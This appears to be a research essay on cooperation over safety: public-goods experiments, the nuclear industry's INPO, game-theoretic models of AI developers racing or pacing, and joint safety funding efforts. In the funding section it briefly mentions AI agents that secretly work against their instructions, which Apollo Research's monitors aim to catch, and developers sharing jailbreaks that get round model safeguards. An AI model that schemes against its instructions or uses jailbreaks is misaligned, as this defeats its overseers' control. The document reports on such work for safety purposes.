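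Each player's cooperation depends on how much the other could withhold. If one player has nearly all the tokens, the other has too little to withhold to influence the first, and cooperation fails.

The researchers recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50 per cent chance of being the last, so players could not know in advance when the game would end. Players knew each other's endowment and productivity and saw each other's contribution after every round. In the table, the minimum discount factor follows from the condition above, and the surplus is the pair's combined payoff minus its 100 tokens.

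| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Minimum discount factor | Average contribution | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8 |
| Aligned (the more productive player has more) | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1 |
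| Misaligned (the more productive player has less) | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | above 1 | 45.5% | 23.1 |

In the misaligned treatment, no amount of patience would make full cooperation worthwhile for the richer player, and contributions were lowest. The richer player gave 40 per cent of its tokens and the poorer one 63 per cent. In an eighth of all rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 of its tokens, while the richer one also gave 25 and kept 50.

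The poor result when only endowments were unequal is harder to explain, because players who expected at least 20 rounds should have been patient enough to meet a threshold of 0.75. Mistakes probably explain it. In simulations by Hauser and colleagues, permanent punishment could not sustain cooperation when players sometimes made mistakes. Under the most successful strategy, a player stops contributing for one round after somebody gives a smaller proportion than the others, and then starts again. This brief penalty deters cheating only if a player loses at least as much from one round without cooperation as they gain by cheating, which requires a threshold of one half or less. The three treatments that meet this condition are the three in which people contributed more than 70 per cent.

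Contributions were about the same in the aligned treatment as when only productivities differed. The surplus was a quarter larger because the more productive player held more of the tokens.

However, the most productive division of resources differs from the safest one. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to groups of any size. For two players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, its formulas imply that cooperation needs the least patience when the more productive player has 69 per cent of the tokens. If both players are very patient, the total payoff is highest when that player has about 93 per cent, but at that division the slightest impatience would end cooperation. In simulations with occasional mistakes, pairs did best when the more productive player had 79 per cent.

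Group size mattered too. When Hübner and colleagues doubled a group from three players to six without changing anyone's productivity, the minimum discount factor rose from 0.005 to 0.238. Their players divide the good between them, so each gets less from a given contribution as the group grows. This would not happen with a good that everyone enjoys in full.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, have since confirmed the main result in a much larger experiment, which tested more than 1,600 people in person in the laboratory. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus, both in pairs and in groups of four. But with a threshold good, unequal endowments lowered the surplus even when the richer players were also more productive.

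The likely reason is that people disagreed about what was fair. A pair can reach the threshold by giving equal amounts, equal proportions or something in between. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) asked 558 participants in a similar game what each player ought to give (*Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*). The most common answer was equal proportions, yet richer players gave a smaller proportion than poorer ones. Pairs got better at reaching the threshold with practice, but actors who get only one attempt at a large project would not have that opportunity.

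All these players could see exactly what their partners had done. Firms and governments usually can't, so they have to pay for monitoring and agree on who will do it.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry has had such an arrangement since 1979. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March, and by December the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that the companies feared one more accident could close every plant in the country, since electricity can come from other sources. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that each operator was "a hostage of every other".

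Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Members pay dues based on their number of sites and reactors. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them from other operators, inspects each plant and rates it from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

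At annual meetings, INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings, company by company, from best to worst. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO also used to send its inspection reports to the whole industry, but its staff softened the language because the chief executives worried about who might read them. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner, though members still know how their peers rank. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said restricting the reports had made discussions more candid.

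If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a member. Suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance. The operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's reports. A plant's rating affects its premium and coverage, according to slides published by CSIS.

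These penalties avoid the difficulty that A faced in punishing B. The other operators lose almost nothing by embarrassing a careless operator or charging it a higher premium, and none of them has to make its own plants less safe. So they have little reason to forgive too soon.

INPO's best-known success was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors repeatedly found serious problems there, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about them. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives, with little effect. An industry panel then criticised the senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors carried out the reforms. But INPO was not acting alone, since the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty.

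### Paying for somebody else's accident

Federal law gives operators a further reason to watch one another. They must carry $500 million of liability insurance for a site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes an additional charge, called a retrospective premium. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, the charge can reach about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge. With 95 reactors taking part, this brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

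But the charge matters only for a very large accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, far too little to trigger the charge today. The $16.3 billion also caps the industry's liability, so operators don't pay for harm beyond that. Fear of losing the whole industry was probably a stronger motive for founding INPO than fear of the premium.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

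The industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of what it could have produced running all year at full power, and had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, a typical plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

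A study by the economist Paul David and colleagues, which Taylor and Wolak cite, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island, and that it fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Peer pressure would produce this pattern if it worked mainly on the worst plants, but government regulation could too, because a regulator also concentrates on those plants.

Federal regulation is the most serious rival explanation. The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident, and around 2012 it had about 4,000 employees, compared with about 360 people at INPO in 2007. According to the National Academies, the NRC also considered stricter rules on how companies managed their plants while the industry was organising its own inspections. The threat of those rules may have helped persuade operators to accept INPO. Because every operator joined at once, there are no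 non-members to compare them with.

Other changes help explain why plants produced more. Output had been rising since the early 1970s, before INPO existed. Some states later began to reward owners for higher output, wholesale electricity markets made each extra hour of operation more profitable, and the number of companies running plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012. The falls in emergency shutdowns and radiation doses are better evidence of improved safety than higher output, which an owner can achieve by putting off a shutdown that the plant needs.

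INPO's inspections have also missed problems. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have serious damage to the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO blamed the plant's poor safety culture, which its inspectors are supposed to detect.

NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, divides the credit among the NRC, INPO and the operators' own efforts. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives most of the credit to the operators' staff. Most plausibly, INPO helped, and did so because it was backed by a regulator with the power to close plants. Ellis himself described self-regulation as neither perfect nor sufficient.

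INPO also worked in an industry where cooperation was unusually easy. Many of its founding members sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a plant. Regulators let them recover the cost of prudent safety work from their customers, and they had little to gain by taking risks. Wholesale markets have since brought some competition, and INPO has survived it, although members don't share data on costs and power sales. That competition has been fairly mild between nuclear operators. Plants with higher running costs usually set the market price, so one nuclear operator loses little when another runs well.

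INPO now faces a harder test with the developers of new reactors. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit. An accident at any of these companies could damage the whole industry, but most have never built a reactor and have far less to lose than an operator with twenty. Insurers may push the companies to join, because insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

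The NRC meanwhile plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by saying that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. If that culture depends partly on the regulator's presence, fewer inspections could weaken it while INPO is trying to bring in companies that have not yet accepted its rules.

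## Models of AI developers choosing between speed and safety

Unlike many of INPO's founding members, AI developers compete for the same customers, and a developer that spends more time on safety may lose its lead. Models of AI development therefore let each developer choose how fast to advance.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

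If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions, s, depend on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions of Δ/e, or full precautions if its lead is at least e. Two equally capable teams take no precautions.

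The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster likelier here. So does more knowledge, which Armstrong and colleagues called an information hazard.

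In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that a more divided industry is more dangerous. In their model, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

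### When the best team may not win

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. In their model, a state that leads by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and over 99 per cent if m is 50. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so a less decisive race is usually safer.

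This also changes how knowledge affects safety. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive. With the parameters of Emery-Xu and colleagues' main comparison, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6.

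The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration, not a test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both states tested the technology. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, both take 45 per cent less care if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally than if only the winner's count, unless they were already taking more than enough.

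### Racing and pacing

Teams in these models choose once and can't respond to one another. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The paper models two profit-maximising firms that can respond to each other, and examines when they would slow down without a government making them.

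Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, at a speed between 0 and 1 that it can change at any time. Safety, which represents progress in safety research or in institutions' preparations, advances at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with the gap between capability and safety. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

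If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, firm 1 earns

profit = e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

until a disaster happens. Its own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Firms that race always go at full speed. Firms that pace stay level with safety and advance at rate g. Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and let racing carry a constant risk of disaster, λ. For firms that start level with safety and currently earn 1 a year, the two courses are worth

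- 1 / [r − g(α − β)] if both pace, and
- 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)] if both race.

Pacing is therefore at least as good for both when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing makes capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, and each unit of capability that both firms add raises profit at rate α − β. The right-hand side of the condition is the extra profit growth from racing, and λ is the risk the firms accept to get it. If the risk grows with distance, the same condition holds for the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount.

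This comparison shows what is best for the two firms jointly, but either may do better by acting differently. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's capability keeps rising. The leader will slow down only if λ exceeds that higher figure. If the firms are level, one firm slowing down alone doesn't reduce the risk, because the other still pushes capabilities past safety.

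These two cut-offs create three regions. If, for illustration, α is 0.2 a year, β 0.1, g 0.5 and r 0.2, the cut-offs are risks of 5 and 10 per cent a year. The table gives each course's value in years of current profit.

| Yearly risk while racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 7.5% | 5.7 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
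| 12% | 4.5 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

The firms still race when the chance of a disaster is 3 per cent a year, or 45 per cent over 20 years, because they count only the profits they would lose themselves.

At 7.5 per cent, both would prefer to pace together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing. The leader's payoff is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced throughout.

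*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting, the risk firms impose on others, and the contest between firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the contest accounts for the whole gap between the two cut-offs. If a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profit, β would be zero and the cut-offs would be the same.

Firms don't always end up pacing, even in an equilibrium that includes it. Those already ahead of safety have to wait for it to catch up, losing growth and remaining at risk in the meantime. In the example with a 7.5 per cent risk, two equal firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.4 years. With a 12 per cent risk, they will wait up to 2.9 years. If catching up would take longer, both keep racing.

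The three regions apply when firms respond only to the current state of capabilities and safety. If firms also respond to past conduct, each can threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh showed that, as long as the risk never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. They also found cases in which firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, even though pacing is safer.

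### A laboratory race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which two people face a similar choice. In each round, a player makes 1 unit of progress by playing safe or 1.5 by playing unsafe, which also gives a higher immediate payoff. The game lasts nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they tie. A winner who played unsafe may lose everything, with a probability that depends on the share of rounds they played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

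The next table shows what a player can expect from sticking to one course for the whole game.

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, a player does best to match the rival, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. People's behaviour was broadly consistent with this. Their choices did not clearly differ between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, but they did vary with the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead, and the player's own first move. The evidence for these links is weaker because it comes from exploratory analysis. An important difference from a shared disaster is that only a winner can suffer the loss in this game.

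Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. The models did not follow a common strategy, and some could recite the rules but could not keep track of the score, so their play is a poor guide to what firms would do.

### When capabilities are hidden

A developer can train a more capable system and keep it inside the company for months. In a second version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and risky only after a fixed lag, L. A firm that exceeds the pace can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but the first firm keeps its lead and earns more until a disaster happens.

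Pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before, their formula gives the following limits.

| Yearly risk while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 1.4 years |
| 7.5% | 4.3 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

Hidden progress matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Below 5 per cent, no amount of openness would help. Racing also remains possible at every level of risk in this version, because neither of the two equal firms can make the world safer by slowing down alone.

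Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag in detecting cheating by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. But they assume that a system poses no risk until its release. If a hidden system can do harm inside the company, cheating endangers both the firm and its rival sooner. This may deter cheating, but it also makes late detection more harmful.

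Faster detection can also discourage firms from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. If they learn somewhat faster, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and that equilibrium returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

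### Restraint and the cost of research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms contribute restraint rather than money. Each firm gives up growth, while safety advances at rate g whatever the firms do. Development is free, nobody pays for safety research, and no money passes between the firms.

If the firms could raise g by pooling research, the cut-offs should fall, though this is an inference from the model and not one of the paper's results. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cut-offs would drop from 5 and 10 per cent to 2.5 and 5 per cent. Pacing would become possible at a risk of 3 per cent, and racing at every point would no longer be an equilibrium at 7.5 per cent.

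Second, the research would be worth paying for only if the firms also paced themselves. It would let pacing firms grow faster, raising the value of pacing from 6.7 to 8 years of profit. Racing firms would gain nothing in this example, because their risk is the same however far they are ahead of safety. If the research cost 2 years of one firm's profit, neither firm would buy it alone for a gain of 1.3 years, but both would gain by splitting the cost. They would then be an intermediate group in Olson's sense.

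Faster safety research would not necessarily end the race, however. Fudenberg and Koh proved this for a risk that starts at zero and rises steadily with distance. As g approaches 1, racing firms pull away from safety so slowly that they run little risk for a long time. With the same profit and discount rates, racing remains an equilibrium at any g if the yearly risk rises by no more than 2 percentage points for each unit of distance. (One unit is what a firm gains in a year at full speed.)

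Racing might also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from safety work. If so, g would be lower when firms race than when they pace, and restraint would be worth more than in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Rivals may not pool research even when doing so would benefit them. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), they would first have to settle how to share intellectual property, write a contract without revealing secrets, and verify that each side complies. The paper concludes that direct cooperation is currently unprofitable and proposes a matchmaker to bring rivals together. In its model of the race, the follower gets a share S of the leader's prize, while a disaster harms both equally. At S = ½ both get the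 same amount, so neither gains by coming first.

Compulsory insurance is another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms do too little exploratory safety research because the initial costs are large and much of the benefit goes to others. If developers had to insure through a company they owned together, they would in effect have to join a research venture.

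### When one rival has more to gain

Fudenberg and Koh's main results assume that both firms have the same profit function. Their result on threats also covers unequal firms. In that result, pacing lasts only if each firm prefers it, so whether it lasts depends on the firm that gains most from its own capability.

For example, suppose firm 2's profit rises with its own capability at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.2. At a yearly risk of 7 per cent, firm 1 values pacing at 6.7 years of profit and racing at 5.9, but firm 2 values pacing at 8 and racing at 8.3, so it would refuse to pace. If their current profits are equal, firm 1 could compensate firm 2 in instalments for its loss of about 0.3 years of profit and still gain.

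*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem between two unequal states. Each state can pause or race, and the paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the states' relative strength and the cost of a catastrophe, both may pause, both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause. In a fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

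In a simplified model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The leader wins 90 per cent of the time if both make the same choice, but only 70 per cent if it pauses and the laggard races. A catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced. If the laggard races, the leader does better by pausing when C is above 0.62. If the leader pauses, the laggard does better by racing when C is below 3.4. Between those values, only the leader pauses, because it has the better chance of a safe win.

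When C is 2, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.61 to 0.90 if the laggard paused too, while the laggard's would fall from 0.165 to 0.10. The leader's gain is more than four times the laggard's loss, so the leader could compensate the laggard and still be better off.

That compensation could be knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, but if technological leadership is very valuable, this works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Some laggards need no compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

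Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more likely. The opinion polls and open letters they cite show that concern is spreading, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by its rival.

### A provider and its business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model that competing businesses use in their own products. The model sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice, and the businesses bear the cost. The provider first invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. The businesses can then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

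The provider's work makes every business safer, while a business's own training helps only itself. Each business wants a certain total level of safety and makes up whatever the provider doesn't supply. So when the provider does more, each business does less, and total safety stays the same until the provider alone supplies more than the businesses wanted. Atlantis, the smaller ally, relied on the larger one in the same way.

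A numerical example shows why the provider may still do too little. Ten businesses each want 12 units of safety, and each unit costs a business 1. The provider can supply q units to all of them at a cost of q²/2. One more unit from the provider saves the businesses 10 in total, but the provider recovers only half of that through flat fees.

| Provider's units | Each business's own units | Provider's cost | Businesses' total cost | Total cost |
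|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12.5 | 70 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The provider stops at 5 units, although 10 would give the businesses the same safety for 12.5 less. The businesses would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has spent its money. If the provider charges by use instead of charging a flat fee, it recovers even less of that money and invests less.

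Competition, by contrast, gives the businesses an incentive to spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profit, because a safer business can win customers from its rivals. If doubling the safety data halves accident costs, ten businesses selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) would each aim for twice the level that maximises the industry's profit. That isn't necessarily too much for society, since the industry's profit doesn't include harm to the public.

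As the number of businesses grows, total safety may fall at first and then rise once the provider is the only one investing in it. With more competitors, each business earns less and so wants less safety, while the provider has more customers and invests more.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum on safety for either the provider or the businesses never lowers total safety, though a very strict one could drive them out of the market. A subsidy to the provider could correct its underinvestment in safety. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so no rival can overtake it while it works on safety. The model also covers ordinary accidents rather than catastrophes.

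### What the models assume

| Model | Who bears the loss from a disaster | Actors | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everybody, but it is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy | Any number | No capabilities, their own, or everybody's |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same | Two | The same |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms lose all future profits | Two | Everything, or rivals' capabilities after a lag |
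| Roussel and colleagues | Both states, and it can exceed the value of winning | Two, unequal | How far apart they are |
| Tsoy | The businesses that use the model | One provider and at least two businesses | All earlier decisions |

Actors hold back only to avoid the part of a disaster's harm that they expect to suffer themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose everything in a disaster. If each disaster instead destroyed half of their profits and left the rest of the harm to the public, pacing would be better for them than racing only if the risk were twice as high, or 10 per cent a year instead of 5 in the example. Legal liability would make firms bear more of the harm, so they would choose pacing at a lower risk.

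Most of these models have two actors, which may make restraint look easier than it is. Restraint is a weakest-link good, because one firm that keeps racing can push capabilities past safety however many others hold back. But a single large developer can pay for much of the research that raises g. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, but only if they all see immediately when one of them stops.

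Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in many of Armstrong and colleagues' cases, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms need it to keep holding back. The results differ because a team that chooses only once may cut corners when it learns how close its rival is, while a firm that can change speed can respond if it sees that its rival has stopped holding back. Developers who publish their capabilities but can't respond to one another may therefore make the race more dangerous without making it easier to hold back.

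## Joint safety funding by AI developers and governments so far

Some AI developers and governments share the cost of safety research or plan to. The sums are small, and most contributors could stop paying without losing much.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI opened the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype. The fund amounts to $12 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum doesn't report how much each donor gave. If the four companies had paid all of it in equal parts, each would have given $3 million.

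The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 in its second, leaving about $2.8 million before running costs. The money goes to outside teams such as Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their instructions. The Frontier Model Forum chose the second-round recipients from over 100 proposals, so more money could probably have funded more research, although some of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

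Those who don't pay into the fund can still use much of what it produces. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, wrote a 322-question test of how well an AI model can help with laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, is withholding about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons until a review of whether they would help an attacker. This restriction does not depend on who paid, so Amazon and Meta, which are not among the named donors, benefit from the fund's work as much as Google does.

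The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. Unless it asks the donors for more, they have no future payments to withhold if another donor fails to contribute, so repeated rounds of funding, which can keep unequal actors paying, do not currently help sustain the fund.

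### What members of the Forum get for their fees

The Forum itself does have regular income from member fees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In June 2026 its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Divided among these six, the 2025 revenue averages $500,000 per member.

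The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a firm to show that it can build or deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), has a record of safety work, and will support the Forum financially for at least three years. The page mentions no penalty for a member that stops paying. The four founders set up the Forum in July 2023, so their first three years ended in July 2026.

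A member that left might lose access to the others' warnings. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks")
- threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's systems
- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help make biological weapons.

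The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This exchange is the closest thing to a club good that AI developers now fund jointly. The club is loose because sharing is voluntary and a member can learn from the others while revealing little. As a comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The comment also suggested that a private channel could help, because a company's lawyers may let it show sensitive research to other developers but not to the public.

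The Forum also plans to try sharing information with developers that are not members. Members would then have less reason to stay, since they might still receive the warnings after leaving. But an attacker who finds a flaw in one company's model may be able to use it against others, and an outsider that fails to fix it can cause harm that members suffer too. The gain in safety may therefore justify weakening the incentive to stay. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have likewise promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

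### The planned Standards Authority

A much larger joint expense may be coming. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good engineers and pay for the computing power for large tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

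The companies first wanted federal oversight, but according to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies now hope to start the Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set voluntary standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. In late September the three were still discussing who could join and whether the body would test models itself, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. They have not announced what members would pay.

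FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator on which the companies are modelling the Authority, can fine its members and expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. If the Authority had no government backing, an AI developer could leave it and go on selling its models. Leaving would hurt the developer's business only if customers, insurers or regulators insisted on the Authority's approval.

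If the Authority tested models and charged for each test, it would depend on income from the companies it was judging and might lose some of it by being strict. If companies instead owed annual dues whatever their results, the Authority would have less incentive to be lenient, though a large member could still threaten to leave.

On 29 September the same companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The signers were the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, and the president of OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord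 on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

The accord divides duties among the companies, and each pays for its own compliance, much as NATO members raise their own forces. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not how thorough that auditor is. A company that cares little about the accord could therefore choose a lenient auditor, just as some NATO members spent exactly the minimum that would satisfy Washington. The Authority plans to certify auditors, which would make lenient ones harder to hire.

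### Testing a competitor's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to share safety work without sharing a budget. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's public models and published its findings. In 2026 they negotiated a legally binding agreement to do more. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would query the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would keep the data it obtained.

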